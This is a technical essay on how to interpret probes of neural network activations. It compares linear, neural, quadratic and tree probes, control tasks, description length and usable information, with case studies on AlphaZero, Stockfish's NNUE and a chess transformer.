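Suppose each side has exactly one bishop, and the concept is whether the two bishops are on squares of the same colour. Let p be +1 if White's bishop is on a light square and −1 if it is on a dark one, and let q be the same for Black's. A linear probe on the raw board can compute p + q, but this is 2 or −2 if the colours match and 0 if they differ, so no single threshold separates the two cases. A neural probe can separate them with just two hidden units, one that outputs p + q when that is positive and one that outputs −(p + q) when that is positive, with each outputting 0 otherwise. The sum of their outputs is 2 if the colours match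 and 0 if they differ, even in positions the probe was not trained on.

With only two hidden units, this probe has much less capacity to memorise random answers than one with 1,000, so its selectivity would be comparatively high. Yet it computed the concept entirely by itself, from activations that only had to encode where the bishops were. High selectivity makes memorising an unlikely explanation for the probe's accuracy, but it can't rule out that the probe learned the rule.

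Some remedies that raise selectivity have the same limitation. Training on fewer examples impairs memorising more than learning a rule, so it favours probes that learn rules, whether or not the network has computed the concept. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for how often a character occurs in a word, avoids memorising by never using the same word in both training and test data. Removing duplicate chess positions has a similar effect but, as with value surrogates, it can't detect when a probe has learned a general rule.

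Hewitt and Liang had reason to focus on memorising, the main danger in their task, because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. Chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, so a probe or value surrogate gains little from memorising whole positions and much more from learning general rules about material, attacks and threats. A chess control would therefore need made-up rules as well as made-up answers.

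## Should a probe be kept simple or made as accurate as possible?

Hewitt and Liang advised limiting a probe's capacity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Whether this is good advice depends on what the probe is meant to measure, and in chess the answer differs between concept probes and value surrogates.

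### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as a way to estimate I(T; R), the amount by which the activations R reduce the uncertainty about a label T, which is called mutual information. Zhu and Rudzicz's formula for a probe's loss, measured here in bits, includes a KL term that is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss.

Every probe gives a lower limit on how much information the activations contain about a concept. A simple probe underestimates that amount, so the most accurate probe gives the tightest limit. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a good score means that the activations encode the concept or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false choice, since a probe can only learn the task from activations that contain the information.

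In the earlier bishop example, suppose the two bishops are equally likely to be on squares of the same colour or of different colours, so H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe on the raw board can't beat guessing, so its loss is 1 bit and its estimate of the information is 0. The neural probe with two hidden units is always right, so its estimate is 1 bit, which is the true value. But the true value is also 1 bit for AlphaZero's input, for every block that preserves the board, and for a network with random weights.

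Pimentel and colleagues prove that if a language model gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that searching for grammar in the activations makes no sense if probing means measuring information. The conclusion is even stronger for chess, because a fixed rule computes nearly every concept label from the board. For these labels, we know without training a probe that the best possible one has an R² of 1 in any layer that preserves the board.

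The layers of real networks probably preserve the board position. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely never gives two different inputs the same activations. The proof doesn't cover AlphaZero's convolutional network, but each block of that network has 16,384 activations, more than the 7,616 numbers in the input.

In practice, the estimates also depend on how easily a probe can learn to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in 6 of 11 languages, including Turkish (2.67 bits, against 2.80 for fastText). The probes had too little data to extract everything, and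 Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should define and measure ease of extraction.

The argument for using the most accurate probe works better for value surrogates, which predict the network's evaluation from concept labels. These labels usually don't identify the position, so nobody knows in advance how well the best possible surrogate would do. A researcher who wants to estimate how much of the evaluation the labels can't explain should therefore use the most accurate surrogate available. A high R² still wouldn't show how the network combines the concepts.

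### Charging a probe for its complexity

Later in 2020, several of the same researchers agreed in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) that we can't learn anything about a network's activations from a probe's accuracy alone, but added that simplicity alone is no better. With the simplest probes, an encoding that records only which word is present seemed to contain more grammatical information than BERT's representations. Similarly, in chess, a linear probe can already read material perfectly from the raw board, so it can't do better with activations from any AlphaZero block.

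Pimentel and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. For one measure of complexity, they shuffle the labels, train the probe on them and record its accuracy on the training data. This measure would also fix AlphaZero's random-number control, because accuracy on the training data reveals memorising that a held-out score misses.

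Description length combines accuracy and complexity in a single number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions need few bits. But Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to send.

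Alice can send the probe's weights explicitly, which Voita and Titov call a variational code, or she can avoid sending them with an online code. For the online code, she sends a first block of labels without any prediction. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, and they retrain after each block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

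where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 100,000 positions with a yes/no label. If a probe guesses until it has seen 1,000 positions and is always right afterwards, the code takes 1,000 bits. If it needs 50,000 positions, the code takes 50,000 bits, even though both probes end up with perfect accuracy.

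Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech tags:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational method also removed hidden units that the probe didn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags on layer 1, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the random tags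 was never shorter.

Measuring description length also involves arbitrary choices. The number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on which weights the sender and receiver consider likely beforehand, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose this assumption to favour a particular probe. An online code avoids this assumption, but its length still depends on the type of probe and how it learns.

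Like selectivity, description length penalises memorising more than learning a short rule, so a probe that learns the bishop rule itself can still have a short code. A short code at AlphaZero's block 10 is therefore weak evidence on its own that AlphaZero has computed the rule. If the code is much shorter at block 10 than at the input, AlphaZero has probably computed part of the rule by that block.

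Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) made this kind of comparison with linear probes in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They probed language models for hidden facts about games, then trained the same kind of linear model on the raw information in the prompt. The raw information was almost enough to estimate how often an opponent chose each move, a task close to counting. But it was nearly useless for finding the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the language models must have transformed the information in those cases.

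### Information that a particular probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that explains why such comparisons make sense. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and define usable information as

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where each H_V is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach, without the activations in the first term and with them in the second. If V contains every possible predictor, this is mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of the label, up to a constant that depends on the chosen error size. The R² of a linear concept probe is therefore already a measure of usable information.

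Processing can increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information for a codebreaker with unlimited computing power but makes the message far more useful to everyone else. A linear probe can extract 0 bits about whether the bishops' colours match from AlphaZero's input. If one activation in a later block encoded whether they matched, the probe could extract 1 bit there. Concept probing is then meaningful again, because it measures whether AlphaZero has made a concept easier to extract.

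The result depends on V, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose choosing it so that the probe has the same structure as the part of the network that receives the activations. They built a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about an English sentence's grammatical structure. But none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled that structure. The method measures how much information a component could use, which may be much more than it uses in practice.

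AlphaZero's value head passes the last block's output through a hidden layer, so a linear probe on that output is simpler than the head itself. A nonlinear probe can still be smaller than a linear one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a compact value head in another network, which reduces each square to two numbers and then uses 48 hidden units. A probe of this shape on an AlphaZero block would have 6,755 weights and constants, fewer than half the linear probe's 16,385, because its first step applies the same weights to every square.

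### A hierarchy of polynomial probes

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a family of simple probes from a thought experiment. Two networks can give identical outputs but store information differently. For example, one could store x and y while the other stores x + y and x − y, with later weights that cancel the difference. A kind of probe that can find a concept in one network should be able to find it in the other. Lee and Kondor therefore require that a family of probes stay the same under every affine change of coordinates, meaning any reversible linear mixing of the activations plus a constant shift.

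They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so the sum of two probes in the family is also in the family, and a fixed number of coefficients describes every probe. They prove that the only families meeting both requirements, apart from the trivial one that always outputs zero, are the polynomials up to some maximum degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of two activations.

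With n inputs, a full quadratic has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 coefficients:

| Inputs | Linear | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Six Stockfish terms | 7 | 28 |
| 13 Stockfish terms | 14 | 105 |
| 116 custom labels | 117 | 6,903 |
| 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero block | 16,385 | 134,242,305 |

A full quadratic in six labels has 28 coefficients: one for the constant, six for the labels, six for their squares and 15 for their pairwise products. A researcher could easily fit these to 100,000 positions. A full quadratic on an AlphaZero block would have more than 1,300 times as many coefficients as there are positions.

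A low-rank quadratic probe has far fewer coefficients than a full one. The simplest version, which multiplies two weighted sums of the activations and adds a linear part, has about 49,000 on an AlphaZero block. Lee and Kondor tested such probes on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using the outputs of 30 linear probes for each word as inputs. In the largest of three language models, a linear combination of these outputs ranked a random matching pair above a random mismatched one 75.5% of the time. The full quadratic reached 87.2% and the low-rank one 95.5%. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it had probably overfitted.

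Probes on the raw activations did 20 to 32 percentage points worse than the low-rank version. A chess researcher might likewise do better by multiplying the outputs of two concept probes, one for attacks on the king and one for queens, than by searching for products among thousands of activations. Low-rank products have also worked directly on a chess network's activations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found Leela's best move two turns ahead with a bilinear probe, which multiplies two sets of activations.

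A probe of limited degree can still compute a concept by itself. Whether the bishops' colours match is a single product, pq, so a quadratic probe can compute it from the raw board.

The theorem also has less bearing on neural probes than it first seems to. A network with 100 hidden units stays the same size after any affine change to its input, because its first layer can absorb the change. Such networks fail Lee and Kondor's second requirement only because the sum of two of them may need 200 hidden units. Lee and Kondor's low-rank quadratics fail it for the same reason.

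Boosted trees depend on the coordinates, since each test uses only one activation. The sparsity penalty McGrath and colleagues used on their linear probes does too, because a concept that depends on one activation may depend on thousands after the activations are mixed. In one of Lee and Kondor's simulations, a quadratic restricted to 50 chosen terms had an R² of −18.3 after a change of coordinates. A full quadratic, converted to the new coordinates, gave the same predictions as before.

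The case for affine changes is weaker in chess because it was made for the last layer of a language model, where a linear readout turns activations into a score for every possible next word. AlphaZero's value head isn't a linear readout, so two networks with identical values could have activations that differ in more complicated ways than an affine change. The theorem also needs at least as many outputs as activations, and the value head has only one output. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have different symmetries. Low-degree polynomials are still a sensible choice for AlphaZero, but the theorem doesn't give a reason to prefer them over other probes.

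Concept labels, unlike activations, have natural coordinates. Material and king safety each mean something to a player, while material plus half of king safety does not. Boosted trees therefore lose little by depending on these coordinates, and a test such as "is king safety below −1?" is easier to read as a result. The choice of coordinates can still matter, since trees may do better with the difference between White's and Black's mobility than with the two separate scores, while a linear surrogate can compute the difference itself.

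The choice of label can determine whether a concept looks linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a network trained on Othello games. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

The same thing could happen in chess. Suppose a network records how much safer the king of the side to move is than the opponent's. Call this difference m, and let s be +1 if White is to move and −1 if Black is. White's advantage in king safety is then s × m, which a linear probe may miss completely and a quadratic probe can find. If the probe were trained to predict m instead, it would not need to be nonlinear.

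### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Testing the effects of changing activations doesn't avoid the problem. Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma" in their earlier-mentioned study of swapped activations. If researchers allow only linear maps between a network and an algorithm, they may miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. If they allow any map, every algorithm matches every network that gives the same outputs. Researchers have no principled rule for deciding how much complexity to allow.

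Besides assuming that each layer preserves the input, the proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every output is reachable from some activations in each layer, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Chess positions are countable. Where the other assumptions hold, the test couldn't distinguish an algorithm that first computes king safety from one that never computes it, because both would match the network as long as they gave the same values as AlphaZero.

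Sutter and colleagues also found that nonlinear maps removed differences between layers. They trained a small network to output true when the inputs were equal within both of two pairs or within neither, and false otherwise. Linear maps matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network. But they stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. The theorem covers maps of unlimited capacity, so a particular nonlinear map can still fail.

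*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also make a network appear to use a concept when it doesn't. One direction in the network's activations may record the concept without affecting the output, while another affects the output but is unrelated to the concept. A linear map can combine the two. In chess, it could combine a direction that records whether the queens are on the board with an unrelated one that raises the value. Swapping activations along the combined direction would then make it look as if AlphaZero used the queens to compute that part of the value. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false features in language models in tests of grammar and two-digit addition.

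### Linear probes and random features

Ordinary linear probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using a simulation with two underlying numbers, z₁ and z₂, each between −1 and 1. They turned these numbers into 256 random cosine waves and passed the waves through a small, untrained neural network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe on its outputs recovered z₁ and z₂ with an R² close to 1.

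This works because each random feature is a different function of z₁ and z₂. With enough features, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth target. A linear probe can therefore succeed because the activations are varied enough, even if the concept accounts for very little of what they represent.

To detect this, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the prediction. They fit a linear model that predicts all the activations f from the underlying numbers z:

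R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where W contains the weights and μ the constants. The result is the share of the activations' total variance that z explains linearly. They compared the random network with networks trained to report z:

| Network with 1,024 hidden units | R² predicting z from activations | R² predicting activations from z |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
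| Trained | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The reverse score has a ceiling, because k numbers can't explain more variance than the k directions in which the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues applied the test to DINOv3, an image model, using the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. In one style of drawing, these positions explained 21% of the variance in the model's activations, and the ceiling was 61%. DINOv3 reached about 35% of the possible score, while an untrained copy reached 5%.

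A network can use a concept that has a low reverse score. Larger versions of DINOv3 recovered the positions more accurately, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of these models' variance. AlphaZero's activations also have to represent the pieces and the possible moves, so king safety would probably have a low reverse score even if it strongly affected the value. Concepts that the network encodes along a curve also get low scores.

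The random-features objection is weaker for complicated chess concepts than the simulation suggests. The simulation had only two underlying numbers, whereas two pieces can occupy two squares of a chessboard in more than 250,000 ways. That is over 15 times the number of activations in an AlphaZero block, so a block of random features that size can't make every such pair available to a linear probe. McGrath and colleagues' results support this, since their linear probes for Stockfish's total score did very badly on early checkpoints. Probe results on the untrained copy of DINOv3 were also uneven, with an average R² of 0.41 for the positions of people and 0.17 for those of the smaller animals.

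## What happened when linear, tree and neural probes were compared on chess networks?

At least two studies have trained linear and neural concept probes on the same chess network. In 2024, Pálsson and Björnsson found that, for Stockfish's NNUE, the accuracy of neural probes indicated how much a concept matters for playing strength slightly better than the accuracy of linear probes did. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues got their lowest scores from a neural probe. The probes in both studies predict concepts from activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about the part of a network's evaluation that a surrogate model fails to predict.

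### Three probes on NNUE

Pálsson and Björnsson compared ridge regression, boosted trees and a neural probe with two hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. They tried ten strengths for the ridge regression's penalty on large weights and fitted the trees with the default settings of LightGBM. They used one million positions from games on the website Lichess because complex probes need more data than simple ones.

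The probes were applied to Stockfish 15.1's NNUE after its second layer. After the first layer, a probe can still recover the input easily, because it only has to undo a single linear step. Beyond the second layer, the calculation splits into eight sub-networks, and the same concept could look different in each. All the concept labels are yes/no, and an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

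### Squeezing a position into 32 numbers

They first tested the probes on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The input was the piece on each square, encoded as 768 yes/no values. The autoencoder turned these into 1,024 numbers, then 64, then 32, and mirrored layers expanded the 32 numbers back to 768. The rebuilt position is computed only from the 32 numbers, so if a probe can tell from it that White has a queen, the 32 numbers must contain that information too.

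As the autoencoder trained, they repeatedly probed the 32 numbers and the rebuilt position for two labels: whether White has a queen, and whether a white queen is on its starting square. For both labels, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers levelled off and then fell, while accuracy on the rebuilt position was still rising or had already reached 100%. The autoencoder was therefore still storing the information, but in a form that could no longer be recovered well with a weighted sum.

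Pálsson writes in his thesis that, of the linear, tree and neural probes, only the neural probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers followed the trend in the rebuilt position. He warns that a drop in a linear probe's score may only mean that information has become nonlinear, and suggests that this could help explain similar drops in AlphaZero.

The autoencoder rebuilt its input with 99.73% accuracy. If that figure counts each of the 768 values separately, it is a little less impressive than it sounds. At most 32 values can be "yes" in a normal position, so a network that always output "no" would be at least 95.8% accurate. The autoencoder would get about two values wrong per position, the equivalent of one piece on the wrong square, so it still clearly preserved most of the board.

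That makes the experiment a poor test of whether a network has computed a concept, though it is still a good way to check whether a probe can find information. The neural probe had 4,321 weights and constants, compared with 33 for the linear probe, so some of its success may come from computation that the autoencoder never did. The autoencoder also compresses its input more than NNUE's much wider first layer does.

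### Hiding concepts from NNUE

Chess researchers can measure a concept's importance by having two versions of a program play each other, which isn't possible in most fields. Pálsson and Björnsson trained NNUE once on a full set of positions and once more for each of six concepts, leaving out every position where that concept was present. Each omission removed less than 14% of the data, and the training program replaced the missing positions with others. According to Pálsson, training one network took about 12 hours on a single graphics card.

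Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths:

| Hidden concept | Positions left out | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
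| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They invented the last concept because they expected it to be useless, and hiding it made no reliable difference. The order of the others mostly agrees with chess literature, which values the bishop pair much more than a pair of knights.

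To check that the restricted networks had changed as intended, they estimated piece values with a linear surrogate. The network that never saw a bishop pair advantage gave the second bishop a lower value than the other networks did. Hiding the knight pair advantage instead raised the value of the second knight, and hiding the rook pair advantage changed little.

The network trained without queen-advantage positions valued the queen only about half a pawn less than usual. It may have learned the rest of the queen's value from positions that stayed in the data, such as those with two queens against one. Leaving out positions therefore seems to weaken a concept without removing it. A program with no concept of a queen's value would surely lose far more than 31.6 Elo. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out positions may also remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

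### Probe accuracy and playing strength

They then asked whether a probe's accuracy predicts how much Elo a concept is worth. They tried three measures: the accuracy on the regular network, the drop in accuracy from the regular network to the one trained without the concept, and the difference between the regular network and an untrained one with random weights. For each measure, they calculated the correlation with the Elo losses. They also fitted a straight line to five of the concepts, used it to predict the Elo loss for the sixth, and repeated this for every concept. The table gives the correlations, with the average prediction errors in brackets:

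| Measure | Ridge | Trees | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 (9.61 Elo) | 0.68 (9.77 Elo) | 0.73 (8.84 Elo) |
| Drop after training without the concept | 0.83 (5.68 Elo) | 0.87 (5.83 Elo) | 0.92 (3.68 Elo) |
| Difference from an untrained network | 0.64 (10.48 Elo) | 0.67 (10.15 Elo) | 0.72 (8.90 Elo) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that neural probes are more reliable than linear ones for judging a concept's importance, and that researchers should look at the drop after retraining when possible. The second point has much better support than the first.

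Each correlation comes from only six concepts. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, so 0.73 is not statistically distinguishable from 0.69, or even from zero. The prediction errors are also weak evidence. Predicting each concept's Elo loss as the average of the other five, without using the probes, gives an average error of 10.2 Elo. Using the neural probe's accuracy on the regular network reduces this error by 1.4 Elo, and using the linear probe's reduces it by 0.6.

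The results are better for the drop after retraining. For the neural probe's correlation of 0.92, the same approximation gives an interval from about 0.43 to 0.99. The prediction error is well below 10.2 for all three probes. But the three probes' intervals overlap almost completely, so it is unclear whether the neural probe is the best.

Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of how important an individual concept is. The probes found the bishop pair and knight pair advantages with nearly identical accuracy, although hiding the bishop pair advantage lowered Elo about twice as much. This is unsurprising, because both labels depend only on which pieces are on the board, and NNUE needs that information regardless of how much value it assigns to a second knight.

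Retraining is a better test because it changes what NNUE has learned but not its input. The restricted network still receives the location of every bishop, so a probe that computed the bishop pair advantage entirely from those locations should be about equally accurate on both networks. Instead, accuracy was notably lower on the restricted network for the queen and bishop pair advantages, and similar for the less important concepts. Probe accuracy on the regular network for those two concepts therefore probably depends partly on what the network learned in training, though the restricted network may also have encoded the same piece information in a form that is harder to probe.

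Using a probe to predict the Elo loss from training a network without a concept has limited practical use in chess, because anyone who has trained such a network can measure the loss by having the two versions play each other. The method would be more useful in fields where retraining is possible but performance is hard to measure.

### The missing control

Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy made every correlation slightly worse, and Pálsson and Björnsson say this baseline did not help. It could still help measure how much of a concept a probe works out by itself, even if it doesn't help predict Elo. Pálsson adds that untrained networks often give surprisingly high probe scores, depending on the architecture. Fully connected layers scramble the input more than the filters in a network like AlphaZero.

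They did not run a control task, so it is unknown how easily the neural probe, with its 110 hidden units, could learn arbitrary answers from NNUE's activations. Language model researchers sometimes run one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes neural probes that recovered a language model's answers in 5 of 10 cases where a standard linear readout had failed. Each was paired with a second probe trained on the same activations with shuffled answers. But none of the test inputs appeared in training, so this control is no better at revealing memorisation than AlphaZero's random target.

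### Labels that a linear probe can't compute

The choice of labels makes the comparison harder to interpret. "Only one side has a queen" is true if White has a queen and Black doesn't, or the other way round. Let w be 1 if White has a queen and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for Black. The label is then

w + b − 2wb,

which contains a product. No weighted sum of w and b can separate the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases, so a linear probe needs other clues unless NNUE has already combined w and b. A neural probe can combine them itself.

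The labels for the bishop, rook and knight pairs have the same form. The other two labels, opposite-coloured bishops and "exactly five pawns", are also nonlinear. The first is the reverse of the matching bishops in the earlier example, and the second is true for one pawn count and false for the counts on either side.

In this form, the queen label doesn't record which side has the queen, so computing it would be of little use to NNUE in evaluating a position. An evaluation needs the difference w − b, which is 1 if only White has a queen, −1 if only Black does and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could read this difference from any layer that encodes w and b separately. If the neural probe predicts the yes/no label more accurately, this may be because the label discards the sign rather than because NNUE encodes queens nonlinearly.

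The study reveals little about the residual of the 2023 surrogate for NNUE, because Pálsson and Björnsson fitted only a linear surrogate for piece values to NNUE's evaluations, and no trees or neural network.

Their experiment with the second bishop came closest to testing for nonlinear effects in the evaluation. The second bishop's estimated value fell when the training data contained no bishop pair advantages, which suggests that NNUE normally learns a bonus for the pair from such positions. Such a bonus would be a nonlinear effect, like the one in Stockfish's imbalance formula. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variance the bonus accounts for.

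### Chess transformers and Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to play without search. It rates individual moves instead of giving each position a single number, so it isn't quite a value network. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that players can't rely on memorised openings.

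The study tested whether the transformer represents human concepts in a general way or only recognises familiar patterns. The standard chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 that experts had labelled with strategic themes. The study used six themes, including knight outposts, open files and diagonals, and control of the centre. For Chess960, experts with ratings above 2200 annotated 240 new positions, 40 for each theme. People assigned these labels by judgement, not by a fixed rule.

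The researchers trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer transformer. The first, a sparse concept vector, is a list of 1,024 weights, most of them close to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that a position with the concept gets a higher weighted sum of activations than one without it. The second is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Both use only the activations for the move the transformer chose. The third is a small neural probe that uses the activations for the whole position.

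These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over the six concepts in the paper's table:

| Training positions | Test positions | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 82.1 | 76.5 | 62.5 |
| Standard | Chess960 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| Both | Both | 82.8 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 |

The neural probe had the lowest accuracy for every concept in all four settings, but it led to the same conclusions. On average, each probe was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 than on standard chess. (The abstract gives a drop of 10–20%, but only 4 of the 18 individual drops reach 10 points.) All three probes also became less accurate in deeper layers, typically falling to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns, and that its representations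 become less human as they become more useful for choosing moves.

The concept vector may have scored higher than logistic regression only because its accuracy was measured differently. It is trained to put pairs of positions in the right order, and if its accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly, its task is easier than classifying single positions. Suppose a probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for positions with the concept and one for those without. A probe that classifies 76.5% of single positions correctly would then order about 85% of pairs correctly, which is more than the concept vector's 82.1%.

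The neural probe's low scores are also weak evidence about how the transformer encodes concepts. Its formula is

S(R) = σ(v₂ᵀ ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂),

where R contains 1,024 activations for each of 79 tokens, the units in which the transformer receives the position and the move. The probe first takes a weighted sum over the 79 tokens, using the same weights v₁ for each of the 1,024 activations. It then adds the constants b₁, replaces negative results with zero (the function ReLU) and combines the 1,024 results with the weights v₂ and the constant b₂. The function σ turns this into a probability.

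This probe has 2,128 weights and constants, about twice as many as the logistic regression. It never combines two activations before the nonlinear step, so it can't form a general product of them. If the transformer represented an attack on the king in one activation and the presence of queens in another, the probe could add their separate effects but not make one depend on the other.

The probe could, however, copy the logistic regression exactly. It would give the move's token a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, and make the constants b₁ large enough that ReLU never receives a negative input and so has no effect. The constants b₂ could then cancel b₁'s contribution, leaving an ordinary weighted sum. The neural probe therefore scored 14 points lower on standard chess because training failed to find a solution the probe can express, not because its input lacks the information. Training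 may have failed because there were so few positions, or because the penalty on large weights also applies to the constants.

More flexible probes can also do worse than simpler ones outside chess. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, reports that a neural probe with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units did worse than logistic regression on word counts. On the last layer of one model, the neural probe raised a score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086, while logistic regression on word counts reached 0.359. The neural probe's low score is better evidence that a concept has faded than a linear probe's would be, because the neural probe can combine activations freely.

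Nobody has ruled out that the concepts remain in nonlinear form in the chess transformer's deeper layers. The autoencoder's linear probe also got worse even though the information about White's queen was still there. A neural probe like the one Pálsson and Björnsson used might recover knight outposts from layer 15, but it would need far more labelled positions than Lomasov and colleagues had.

The drop on Chess960 could also arise because a probe trained on standard positions learns clues that happen to accompany a concept there, such as the usual squares for certain pieces, but are missing in Chess960. The probe would then fail even if the transformer represented the concept equally well in both games. Training on Chess960 alone should avoid this, but each probe had only about 32 training examples of its concept, because there were 40 positions per concept and a fifth were held out for testing.

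## What do the activations of AlphaZero and Leela show about nonlinear encoding?

Linear probes recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, but some of those concepts become harder to recover in the later blocks. Nonlinear encoding could explain this, but so could several other things. Researchers once thought they had found nonlinear encoding in a network trained on the board game Othello, but the apparent nonlinearity disappeared when others defined the labels differently, so caution is sensible here.

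### AlphaZero's sparse probes

For a concept with a numerical label c, McGrath and colleagues chose the probe's weights w and constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where z is the list of 16,384 activations after one block and N is the number of training positions. The first part is the average squared error. The second, an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of weight, so a weight stays at zero unless it reduces the error by more than it costs. They tried λ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical labels and kept the value that worked best on a separate set of positions.

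The probe for Stockfish 8's total score was surprisingly accurate, with an R² above 0.75 from about block 10 onwards in every checkpoint after 64,000 training steps. Material makes up much of that score, so a probe that recovered only material would already predict part of it. Probes for some narrower concepts were also accurate, such as whether the opponent threatens mate in one, for which accuracy rises all the way through the network.

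The low capacity was meant to keep the probes from learning relationships of their own, so a high R² is good evidence that the concept is available in a simple form. A low R² is much harder to interpret, partly because of the L1 penalty.

### How sparsity alone can lower R²

McGrath and colleagues imagine a network in which 64 of the activations, one per square, record whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen. If it can, the activation for the queen's square is positive and the others are zero. Adding up the 64 activations gives the right answer, but this takes 64 weights. The penalty may leave weights only on the squares where the queen is most often in danger, and R² then falls below 1 even though the activations encode the information completely and linearly.

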